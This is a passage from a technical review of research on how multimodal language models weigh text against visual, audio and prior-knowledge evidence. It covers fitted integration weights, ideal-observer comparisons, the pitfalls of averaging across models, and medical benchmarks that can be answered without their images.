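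The rule that uses only one input fits poorly, which suggests that the models blend both inputs. Adding an interaction between the passage and the photograph improved R² by at most 0.001. Fitting the weight of the prior mattered a little for Qwen3.5-4B, where the prior had only 0.53 to 0.66 of the weight that Bayes' rule implies.

Nearly all the fitted weights are below 1, so part of their advantage over fixed weights of 1 comes from giving less weight to both text and vision. That advantage is therefore not by itself evidence of a bias between the two. A comparison with a rule that fits a single weight for both inputs would have tested for a bias more directly, but Barua and colleagues do not report one.

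They also degraded the inputs in new ways, by blacking out part of each image and having a language model write passages that gave progressively less support for the answer. For a question about the brand of a man's skis, the original passage described the name Rossignol as clearly visible, a weaker one mentioned a well-known French brand, and the weakest described only the slope and the gates. The old weights predicted the new margins almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower. The weights therefore don't depend much on how the researchers weaken the evidence.

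### Stronger evidence with a smaller weight

With intact inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the text on RealworldQA, the dataset of real-world scenes, and towards the image on DocVQA. Judged by its answers alone, the model seems to trust text in one test and distrust it in the other. The fitted values give a different account:

| Qwen3.5-4B | DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of text relative to vision | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.675 |
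| Average text evidence relative to visual evidence | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Contribution of text relative to vision | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.94 |

On RealworldQA, the average evidence strength was 4.768 for the text and −1.653 for the image. The weights were 0.477 and 0.707, so the text contributed about 2.27 (0.477 × 4.768) and the image about −1.17 (0.707 × −1.653). The text contributed 1.94 times as much as the image, even though its weight was only about two thirds of the image's. With equal weights, it would have contributed 2.88 times as much, so the model's weighting made it follow the text less.

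On DocVQA, the relative weight was nearly the same, but the image evidence was much stronger, and the two contributions almost cancelled. A blur of only 2 pixels moved the model's average preference to the text, probably because it made small print illegible.

The formula also shows what the controlled comparison from earlier measures. Without the passage, the margin is e_V + π_0. Subtracting this from the margin with both inputs gives

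effect toward the cue = β_T·e_T + (β_V − 1)·e_V

For Qwen3.5-4B on RealworldQA, the effect toward the cue is 2.27 + 0.48, or about 2.76. The 0.48 comes from the model giving the image less weight when the passage is present. A large effect can therefore reflect strong text evidence, a high weight on text, or a reduced weight on the image.

Some models do give text more weight. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQAv2, the text evidence was only 1.40 times as strong as the visual evidence, but the model weighted it 1.449 times as heavily, so the text contributed about twice as much as the image. The ratio was similar for Qwen3.5-4B on RealworldQA, but for nearly the opposite reason.

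Barua and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma3-12B, which brought the total to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The text evidence was stronger in all 21, but the fitted weight on text was higher than the weight on vision in only six, and several of those depended on the fitting method. Errors in measuring evidence strength make fitted weights too small, and may affect text and vision unequally. When the researchers reduced these errors by averaging the margins within each condition before fitting, the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealworldQA fell from 1.44 to 1.09. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQAv2 has a ratio clearly above 1 with both methods.

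The argument that these models have blind faith in text assumes that the text and the image provide equally strong evidence, which usually doesn't hold. Barua and colleagues note that it is similarly unclear whether models are following the text or giving it too much weight in reports that text-following varies with the complexity of the query.

### When poor eyesight counts as weak evidence

The visual evidence strength measures how much information the model extracts from a picture, which may be much less than the picture contains. Given only the intact image, the models favoured the image's intended answer over the text's on 69% to 91% of items, depending on the model and dataset. Given only the passage, they favoured the text's intended answer on 92% to 96%. On up to 31% of items, then, the model favoured the text's answer without having seen the text. Some of those pictures may be ambiguous,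 but if a person can see a green traffic light and the model can't, the photograph still counts as weak evidence in the formula.

A model can give a wrong answer because its visual evidence is weak or because it gives text too much weight. Better vision would help in the first case, while in the second the model needs to combine its inputs differently. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with matching text and some with corrupted or irrelevant text. Its accuracy on photographs with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy without any description fell slightly, from 79.5% to 77.5%. Since the model had become no better at interpreting the photographs, the training must have reduced the influence of the text. Accuracy with matching text also fell, from 92.3% to 87.6%.

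The largest model in Barua and colleagues' experiments has 12 billion parameters, so the weights they report may not hold for large commercial systems. Their margins also compare two prepared answers and don't measure what a model would write freely. The sign of the margin usually matched what the models chose after reasoning, but the models were still choosing between the same two answers and couldn't respond with "white" or "I can't tell."

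### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built ConText-VQA, separated ability from preference in another way in *When Modalities Conflict*. They drew coloured shapes and made the colour harder to identify by shrinking the target, covering part of it or adding other shapes. They also wrote texts of varying difficulty that contradicted the image. An easy one stated that the square was blue, while a harder one stated that it was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

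They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model gives all the probability to one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

With H_t for the text alone and H_v for the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

ΔH runs from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain from the text. If H_t is 0.2 and H_v is 0.6, ΔH is 2 × (−0.4)/0.8, or −1.

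In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of ΔH at which it follows each input half the time, and treat that value as the model's underlying preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they followed the text half the time only when they were more certain from the text than from the image. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero.

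Judged by the balance point, the text-following rate ranked two of the Qwen models in the wrong order. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of these images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, so it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

Entropy is a cruder measure than evidence strength because it measures only how spread out the probabilities are, not which answer they favour. The formula for ΔH also discards the overall level of uncertainty. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same −1 as entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain from each input in the first case and unsure from each in the second. When Zhang and colleagues split the items by total entropy, text-following still fell as ΔH rose in both halves, but the balance points were closer to zero when total entropy was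 high. A balance point therefore describes a model on a particular set of items, much as Barua and colleagues' weights do.

### Comparing a model with an ideal observer

Neither method establishes how much weight the text should have had. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tried to determine this with a task whose best answer can be calculated. Six open-weight models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, and a sentence gave its position as an interval. The researchers used six levels of blur for the blob and six widths for the interval, and made the two sources disagree by 0.05 or 0.10.

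Suppose the image puts the marker at 0.60 and the middle of the stated interval is 0.50. An answer of 0.53 is three tenths of the way from the text's value to the image's, so the model gave the image a weight of 0.3. An ideal observer would set the weight by how precise each source is. If the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_I for the image and σ_T for the text, the ideal image weight is

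(1/σ_I²) / (1/σ_I² + 1/σ_T²)

With σ_I = 0.05 and σ_T = 0.10, the image's weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and the ideal answer is 0.58. Xie and Alanwar estimated each model's precision from its errors with one source at a time, so the ideal already allows for poor visual perception. They also calculated a second ideal that treats every position within the stated interval as equally likely, which is closer to what the sentence means.

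The table shows how much the models' image weights changed per unit change in the ideal weight. A slope of 1 would mean that a model adjusted fully to changes in reliability.

| Model | Slope, bell-curve ideal | Slope, interval ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
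| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models relied more on the image when it deserved more weight, but most adjusted too little. A low slope alone doesn't show that a model favours text, since a model that always weighted image and text equally would have a slope of zero. The average weights are better evidence. The models gave the image between 0.01 and 0.49 of the weight on average, while the ideal was between 0.15 and 0.54. This supports the claim that at least the weaker models give text too much weight. Models also sometimes gave text too little weight. When the image was clear and the sentence gave the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B still put 0.70 of the weight on the image.

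The average weights don't show whether a model combined the two sources in each answer or switched between them. Between 39% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. In the example, a model that answers 0.50 seven times and 0.60 three times has the same average weight of 0.3 as one that always answers 0.53, but the first model never combines the two sources. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barua and colleagues' finding that models blend evidence. A model's probabilities can shift gradually with the evidence while each written answer comes from one source.

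The results also depend on experimental choices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B adjusts almost perfectly when measured against one ideal, but by about two thirds when measured against another. The wording of the prompt also changed the weights. Four of the six models share a Qwen language component, and the two that don't, Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal, were the worst at reading the ruler and fell furthest below the ideal.

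### The same passage as text and as an image

A photograph and a passage differ in both content and format, and either difference could make the text stronger evidence. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) held the content fixed by giving models the same passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of the words. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The passage contradicted the model's earlier answer from memory, so the conflict was with the model's prior knowledge, not with a photograph.

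Lee and colleagues counted a model as following the passage only if all three of its sampled answers followed it. On ConflictQA, one of their two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 32 percentage points more often when it was an image than when it was text. The published gaps imply rates of about 53% for the image and 21% for the text. GPT-5.4 followed the image version 10.8 points more often. Nine of the 13 models followed the image version more often, while both LLaVA models followed the text version more often. For most of the open-weight models, the difference was only a few points.

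Presenting a cue as text therefore doesn't always give it more influence than presenting it as an image. The model received only one version at a time, so the gap between versions reflects a difference in evidence strength and doesn't measure integration weights. Poor legibility can explain why a model follows the image version less, but it can hardly explain why a model follows that version more.

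Image processing can strongly affect whether a model follows the image or the text. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images that they had cut up and resized in the way LLaVA does. They measured its preference with a normalised gap, which is the rate of following the image minus the rate of following the text, as a percentage of the two rates' sum. On NQ-SWAP, the gap changed from +9.7, which favours the image, to −37.2, which favours the text, although the model's weights and the words in the passage were the same. Giving LLaVA images processed in Qwen's way changed its gap only from −34.9 to −30.9, so image processing doesn't fully explain the preference.

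Lee and colleagues also gave the models two different false passages at once, one as text and one as an image. For eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA, the preferred format changed with the order of the passages. InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came last, with a normalised gap of −93.0 (favouring text) when the image came first and +58.8 (favouring the image) when the text came first. Deng and colleagues found the opposite with Phi3.5, which followed the text more when the text came first. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage, so their weights may partly reflect the order of the prompt.

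## Why an average over models can mislead

Researchers often sum up a text effect as one average over the models they tested, such as the 48.2% loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found after persuasive messages. The case against relying on such an average has three steps:

1. The same text can move different models in opposite directions.
2. The average then depends on which models the researchers chose.
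3. So it may describe none of those models, and a different choice could reverse its sign.

### Four models and their mean

Wang, Yao and colleagues added unrelated sentences to yes/no questions and measured the change in the share of "yes" answers in four models. On the 4,525 questions from GQA, in the possibly-related condition, the changes were +9.1, −12.6, −29.9 and −4.2 percentage points. The mean of −9.4 is misleading because one model moved towards "yes" while the other three moved towards "no", and no model is within three points of the mean. The standard deviation is 16.3 points.

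The mean also depends heavily on single models. It would be −2.6 points without the model that fell by 29.9, and −15.6 without the one that rose by 9.1.

The models responded differently to the same text, and chance in the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement. On each question, the text can change the count of "yes" answers by −1, 0 or +1, so the standard error of a model's average change is at most 1/√4525, or 1.5 points. Even the smallest of the four changes, −4.2 points, is more than twice that in size.

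### Cancellation across kinds of text

An average over items can hide as much as an average over models. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 70% of two-option questions correctly without text, 90% with a shortcut cue, and 50% with a conflicting cue. On a test with equal numbers of each cue, the average effect on accuracy is zero, the same as for a model that ignores text. Yet both kinds of cue raised this model's agreement with the text by 20 points.

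Something similar happened in *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 20 models to guess the coordinates where a photograph was taken. The 5,111 web photographs and street views contained signs or other writing. An image-editing model made four versions of each scene, one with the selected writing removed and three with new writing in its place. The score is 100 for an exact guess and falls to 50 at an error of about 138 km. The table shows the change in score compared with the same scenes without the writing, calculated from the published averages.

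| New writing | Mean change | Range over the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the true region or language | +6.7 | +3.8 to +10.1 |
| Unrelated | −7.0 | −10.7 to −4.0 |
| Names a place on another continent | −7.8 | −10.7 to −5.2 |

Every model improved with fitting text and got worse with conflicting text. But averaging the first and last rows gives −0.6, which would make it seem that the models hardly use signs.

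The unrelated text lowered the score nearly as much as the conflicting text did. But it wasn't strictly irrelevant, because the researchers asked for a different language or script, and a sign in the wrong script is a clue to the wrong region.

Li and colleagues also measured whether the conflicting sign moved guesses towards the place it named. The average guess moved closer to that place in all 20 models, by 343 to 1,926 km, but these averages describe typical photographs badly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mean movement was 907 km, but the median was zero, and only 44.5% of guesses moved closer. A minority of very large jumps produced the mean. In one photograph, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed within 2 km of the true location when the writing was missing. After the edit added a sign welcoming visitors to the port of Marseille, the model guessed Marseille, 9,575 km away.

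### Different tasks, different signs

The sign can also change with the task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave five models pictures and texts that supported different answers. The models had to decide whether two points in a graph were connected, decide whether a function was convex, find the roots of a polynomial, choose the right answer to a science question, and judge whether a statement about a photograph was true. For example, a plot of a polynomial was paired with its formula with one root changed.

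Their measure is the percentage of answers that match the picture minus the percentage that match the text. A positive value therefore means a preference for the picture. They counted only the items that a model had answered correctly when the picture and text agreed. These are the values in the preprint, with a column of means added:

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Mean |
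|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 | +28.7 |
| Convexity | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 | −44.0 |
| Roots | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 | −0.7 |
| Science | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 | −21.6 |
| Photographs | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 | −53.2 |

The preprint gives the range as +56.8 to −74.4, which matches the table. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 gives it as +56.8 to −85.1, so at least one value changed between the two versions.

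In the row for roots, every model is at least 29 points from zero, but the mean is almost exactly zero because the two OpenAI models follow the plot and the other three follow the formula. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that the models have no preference.

Differences in evidence strength explain much of this split. The plots marked the roots in red. The OpenAI models found 97% to 99% of the roots from the plot alone and 35% to 39% from the formula alone. The other three models found only 17% to 31% from the plot.

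The preferences also shifted with difficulty. On small graphs, the models tended to follow the text, which listed the connections in a matrix, but on graphs with 32 or more connections, most models followed only the picture. The models strongly preferred the formula for polynomials of degree 1 but relied on it much less from degree 2 upwards. So even a single cell of the table can average over opposite preferences, and a different mix of easy and hard items would change its value.

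Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that less capable models tend to lean more towards text. The table supports this only in part. On convexity, GPT-4o leans towards text the most and Qwen2-VL-7B the least. Averaged over the five tasks, Llama-3.2-90B, the largest of the open-weight models, leans towards text the most.

The figures for photographs may also exaggerate the preference for text. Every statement in that task was true of its picture, and the altered text always implied that the statement was false, so a tendency to answer "false" would look like a preference for text. Given only the picture, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "true" for just 7.8% of the statements.

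### Models that also take sound

If the preference depends on which models were sampled, a general claim about text can fail for a new kind of model. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound together. They combined a picture, a recording and a sentence, each about a different subject, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument, and asked what the example was mainly about. Each of the three answer options matched one input.

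Eight of the ten models chose the picture's subject more than half the time on 1,000 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, chose the picture in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, chose the text in 52% of cases. All ten models preferred the picture when the researchers supplied only text and a picture.

Adding a recording changed how Ming-Lite-Omni balanced text and picture, even though the model followed the recording itself on only 1% of items. It followed the text on 52%, which leaves at most 47% for the picture. A 5-point gap on 1,000 items is within sampling error, so the recording may have removed the model's preference for the picture without creating one for text.

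Yan and colleagues overstate the contrast between their result and the "absolute text dominance" of older models, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the image more often than the text in all four of Deng and colleagues' tests. The tasks also differed. Yan and colleagues asked what an example is "mainly about", which, unlike Deng and colleagues' questions, has no correct answer when the example's parts disagree, and the picture is a reasonable choice. The results are good evidence that a preference for text isn't universal, but they don't show that newer models rely less on text on the same task.

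### Odds ratios in speech emotion recognition

An effect can also change sign when one model is tested on several collections of speech. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, examined whether models misjudge a speaker's emotion more often when the words and the voice disagree. They rated the words and the voice separately for pleasantness, intensity and control, and turned the distance between the two ratings into a mismatch score. They then estimated how the odds of an error (errors divided by correct answers) change when the score rises by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1.2 means the odds rise by 20%, and a ratio below 1 means they fall.

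The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-audio, adjusted for emotion, clip length and other features, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Speech | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| Acted sentences (eNTERFACE'05) | 0.85 (0.73–0.98) | 1.25 (1.04–1.49) |
| Television dialogue (MELD) | 1.11 (1.00–1.24) | 1.15 (1.04–1.28) |
| Online opinion videos (CMU-MOSEI) | 1.22 (1.12–1.33) | 1.20 (1.11–1.30) |
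| Geometric mean | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The mean of 1.20 is a fair summary of the right-hand column. Judging by the mean of 1.05, mismatch seems to hardly matter when the model has only the transcript, but the ratio is clearly below 1 for the acted sentences and clearly above 1 for the opinion videos. These ratios describe how errors vary with mismatch and do not measure the effect of adding text. In the transcript-only condition, the model did not receive the voice recording, so any association between mismatch and errors must come from the sentences themselves.

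Jing and Laban also gave the acted sentences' transcripts to a text-only model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and GPT-audio had almost the same accuracy (83.2% and 81.8%), but their odds ratios were 1.12 (0.91–1.37) and 0.78 (0.63–0.97), which Jing and Laban describe as a reversal of sign. The interval for GPT-5.2 includes 1, so its ratio is compatible with no association. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the evidence that the models differ is stronger than the evidence that the sign reverses.

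### Rankings and composite scores

Ranking the models instead of averaging them keeps their differences visible, but it can turn noise into an order. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, played recordings to six audio models together with a false statement about the speaker, such as that a woman was a man or that a happy voice was angry. The prompt warned that the statement might not match the recording. These are the text-following rates, in per cent:

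| Model | Emotion | Speaker's gender | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audex | 98.7 | 96.4 | 34.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 24.7 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 68.8 | 98.5 | 20.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 93.1 | 96.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.7 | 94.9 | 58.5 |
| SALMONN | 83.9 | 70.7 | 56.1 |

DeSTA2.5 follows the text more often than any other model on gender and less often than any other on the other two, so the models have no single order. Banerjee and colleagues describe the five models other than SALMONN as statistically indistinguishable on gender, despite a spread of 8 points, and warn against ranking them. But in their pairwise McNemar tests, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 differs significantly from three of the other four. The tests support the warning for the remaining four models, whose rates range from 94.9% to 98.5%.

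Similar rates can also have different causes. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal followed the false statement about gender almost equally often. Qwen2-Audio did so even though it identified the gender correctly in 98.7% of cases from the recording alone. Phi-4-multimodal was correct in only 51.3% of cases, which is close to guessing, so it got little information from the recording that could contradict the statement.

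A composite score creates a different problem, because its weights decide what the ranking measures. Li and colleagues combine each model's capability C with its robustness R:

overall score = 100 × C^0.40 × R^0.60

C is the average location score on the original photographs and on those without the writing. R is a weighted sum of four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.22·ρ_unrelated + 0.44·ρ_conflict + 0.17·q_error + 0.17·q_target

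The two ρ terms are the shares of its no-writing score that a model keeps when the writing is unrelated and when it is conflicting. q_error falls as conflicting writing adds more to the distance error, and q_target falls as more guesses land within 50 km of the place named on the sign.

Qwen3-VL-30B, with C = 0.37 and R = 0.80, ranks fourth in robustness but eleventh overall. Seed-2.0-Pro, with C = 0.55 and R = 0.71, ranks eleventh in robustness but sixth overall. A reader who wants a model that resists misleading signs could choose the wrong one by relying on the overall ranking.

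The researchers tested whether the ranking depends on the weights they chose. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Changing both exponents to 0.5 had the largest effect, with τ = 0.905, which means that about nine of the 190 pairs among the twenty models reversed order. This shows that the overall ranking is stable under modest changes to the weights. Ranking by R alone, which the test did not include, reverses 24 pairs and gives a τ of about 0.75.

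### When a mean is sound, and what to report with it

A mean is a reasonable summary when an effect has the same direction in every model. Conflicting signs lowered the location score of all 20 models by an average of about 8 points, and each model's drop was within 3 points of that average. Kang and colleagues also found a difference in the same direction across all 14 models when they compared damaged images and sound with missing ones.

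A mean can be the right measure even when the signs differ, if the question is about a defined population of models. Suppose a company sends 70% of its questions to the GQA model that changed by +9.1 points and 10% to each of the other three. The company's expected change in "yes" answers is 0.7 × 9.1 − 0.1 × (12.6 + 29.9 + 4.2), or +1.7 points. The equally weighted mean of −9.4 points has the wrong sign for this company.

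Most researchers have no such population, and their readers want to know what a model outside the test would do. A prediction interval addresses that question. For k models whose effects have standard deviation s, the usual formula is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t depends on the number of models and is 3.18 for four models and 2.09 for twenty. A confidence interval for the mean replaces the square root with √(1/k), so it shrinks towards zero width as researchers add models. The prediction interval doesn't, because testing more models doesn't make the models more alike.

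| | GQA, change in "yes" answers | Location score, conflicting signs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 20 |
| Mean effect | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Models with a positive / negative effect | 1 / 3 | 0 / 20 |
| Standard deviation between models | 16.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −35.4 to +16.6 | −8.6 to −7.0 |
| 95% prediction interval for another model | −67.5 to +48.7 | −11.5 to −4.1 |

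The two means are similar, but their prediction intervals are very different. Another model would probably lose between 4 and 12 points on the location test, but the GQA results don't show whether its score would rise or fall.

The formula assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the models are independent draws from one population, and neither assumption is safe. The 20 models come from seven companies, and Google's four all lose between 5.4 and 6.3 points. There are therefore fewer than 20 independent results, and the interval should be somewhat wider. Giving each company equal weight changes the mean only from −7.8 to −8.2.

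Each model's effect also needs its own interval, because noise can look like disagreement between models when only the signs are counted. In the *Mixed Signals* table, Qwen2-VL-7B's +6.0 on science comes from about 84 questions, so its 95% interval could extend 21 points either way. For the opinion videos with sound, Jing and Laban report odds ratios of 1.20 for GPT-audio, 0.96 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 for GLM-4-Voice. Only GPT-audio's interval excludes 1, so the count should be one positive effect and two unclear ones.

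The same noise inflates the measured spread between models. Subtracting the average squared standard error from s² gives an estimate of the real between-model variance. The correction is negligible on GQA, at most 2.2 out of 267. On a test with fewer than 100 questions, noise could account for much of the apparent variation.

The most recent large commercial models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the location test, fitting text raised their scores by 7.5, 6.8 and 7.0 points respectively, and conflicting text lowered them by 6.1, 6.4 and 5.8. The prediction interval applies to a later model only if that model comes from the same population, and the population would change if a company trained a model to distrust signs.

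## Conditioning the test on the task

Reporting each model separately does not show whether a change of answer was a mistake. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a hazy patch in one lung, and the candidate answers are pneumonia and a bruised lung. From the X-ray alone, pneumonia is three times as likely as a bruised lung. The patient's history describes a fall from a ladder an hour ago, with no fever or cough. Such a history is twelve times as probable with a bruised lung as with pneumonia. If the X-ray and the history are independent given the diagnosis, Bayes' rule gives combined odds of 12/3, or 4 to 1, in favour of a bruised lung.

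A model might answer "pneumonia" without the patient's history and "bruised lung" with it. If the question was "What is the most likely diagnosis, given the image and the history?", the model used its evidence well. If the question was "What does the image show?", the change was an error, because the history did not alter the image. The flip rate counts one flip in both cases, and the effect toward the cue has the same sign and size, so neither measure shows whether the change was an error. Testers therefore need task conditioning, which means deciding what the text may contribute to a task before scoring its effect, and reporting the results separately for each such rule.

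When the question is "What does the image show?", the image is the designated modality, so it determines the correct answer and the history should ideally have no effect. When the question asks for a diagnosis, neither input determines the answer alone. The reference answer has to come from another source, such as a later scan, and the ideal effect of the history depends on how much it reveals about the diagnosis.

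In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) treat the image as the designated modality throughout their test but caution against using this rule to settle every disagreement between text and image. When an image is ambiguous, poor in quality or deceptive, it may be better for a model to point out the conflict, ask for clarification or decline to answer. A model gets credit for these responses only if the test is designed to accept them.

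### May the text count as evidence?

In medicine, text is often relevant to interpreting an image. *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* points out that pathologists and radiologists use clinical context when they write reports. A patient's age, symptoms and MRI features help them interpret microscope images of brain tumours.

Buckley and colleagues (2026, *Nature Communications*) tested eight models on 1,090 medical cases. Informative text raised accuracy, and a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis lowered it. Neither change should occur if the task is to read the image. If the task is to reach a diagnosis, however, a doctor would want the rise, and only the fall needs explaining. Even the fall could be reasonable if the suggestion seemed to come from a colleague who is usually right.

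How far a model should follow a suggestion depends on how often such suggestions are correct. In Park and Park's experiment with retinal photographs, a sentence naming the correct condition raised accuracy by 10 points, and one naming the wrong condition lowered it by 29. If a share r of the sentences is correct, the expected change in points is

10r − 29(1 − r)

The notes leave accuracy unchanged when the share of correct notes, r, is 29/39, or 74%. In a clinic where 90% of the notes are correct, they would raise this model's accuracy by about 6 points, although they lower it in a test where only half are correct. A rule that lets text count as evidence should therefore state how reliable the text is, because otherwise the tester's choice of notes determines whether the model seems to benefit from them.

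### Does the item need the image?

A test of image reading needs items that people can't answer without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked this by removing the images from two sets of medical multiple-choice questions, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
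|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

On JAMA, GPT-5 kept 96% of its accuracy without images. Either the case descriptions are enough to answer most of the questions, or some of the questions were in the model's training data, since many benchmark questions are public. Neither possibility matters much to someone who wants to know whether a model can solve written cases. But high accuracy on JAMA is poor evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

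Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the picture was necessary. Many ask for the diagnosis. Without the pictures, GPT-5 and o3 each answered 37.7% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 37.1% correctly, while guessing among the five options would give 20%.

The answer options probably contained clues to some of the answers. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20%, which is no better than chance. The clue must therefore have come from the original set of options, not from the question and correct option alone. GPT-5 may have recognised the set, or one diagnosis may have been more common than the rest. With the picture, replacing the options raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong ones were now easy to rule out. Removing every caption and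 hint from a test may still leave a textual cue in the options.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on these questions without the pictures because it often refused to answer. If the picture is necessary, refusing is the best response, but it puts GPT-4o last on plain accuracy. GPT-4o's large drop on the full NEJM set may also come partly from refusals.

For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this drop as brittle reliance on learned links between pictures and answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder.

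The same figures show that GPT-5 did use the pictures. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two accuracies could total at most 100%. GPT-5's total 135%, so it answered both versions correctly on at least 35% of the questions, and on those it must have changed its answer to match the picture.

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, ran a similar check on 23 benchmarks, but they swapped inputs between items because a blank image is itself unusual. They gave the models the correct image and question, only one of the two with a random replacement for the other, or random replacements for both. The answer options stayed the same. Their main results are majority votes of three open-weight Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. These are the accuracies on four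 of the benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Both correct | Correct question only | Correct image only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (objects in photographs) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |

POPE requires both the picture and the question, because it asks questions with opposite answers about the same pictures. AI2D questions can often be answered from general knowledge. On MMBench, the models did nearly as well with a random question as with the real one, probably because only one of the options fits the picture. Madaan and colleagues found only four benchmarks that depend mainly on the picture and question together: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs.

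Even those four are not uniform. On the COCO questions about the relative position of two objects, the question alone gave 54% accuracy, compared with 32% when both inputs were random, so many of these questions can be answered without the picture. On the counting questions, the question alone gave 4%, compared with 22% for random inputs. Testers therefore have to check individual items, or at least question types, rather than rely on a benchmark's reputation.

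### Sorting individual items

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called SRCoD. It sorts items into four kinds: redundant (either input alone is enough), visual-dominant, textual-dominant and synergistic (both are needed). For example, a question that asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map highlighting Wyoming is redundant.

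SRCoD starts from the answers of many models to each item with both inputs, with one and with neither. It fits a statistical model that separates the ability of the models from the difficulty of the item, and uses an estimate of the information in the item itself to steer the result. This produces four probabilities of a correct answer by an average model: p_0 with neither input, p_v with the image, p_t with the text and p_vt with both. The score for each kind is a difference between them:

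redundant = min(p_v, p_t) − p_0

visual-dominant = p_v − max(p_t, p_0)

textual-dominant = p_t − max(p_v, p_0)

synergistic = p_vt − max(p_v, p_t)

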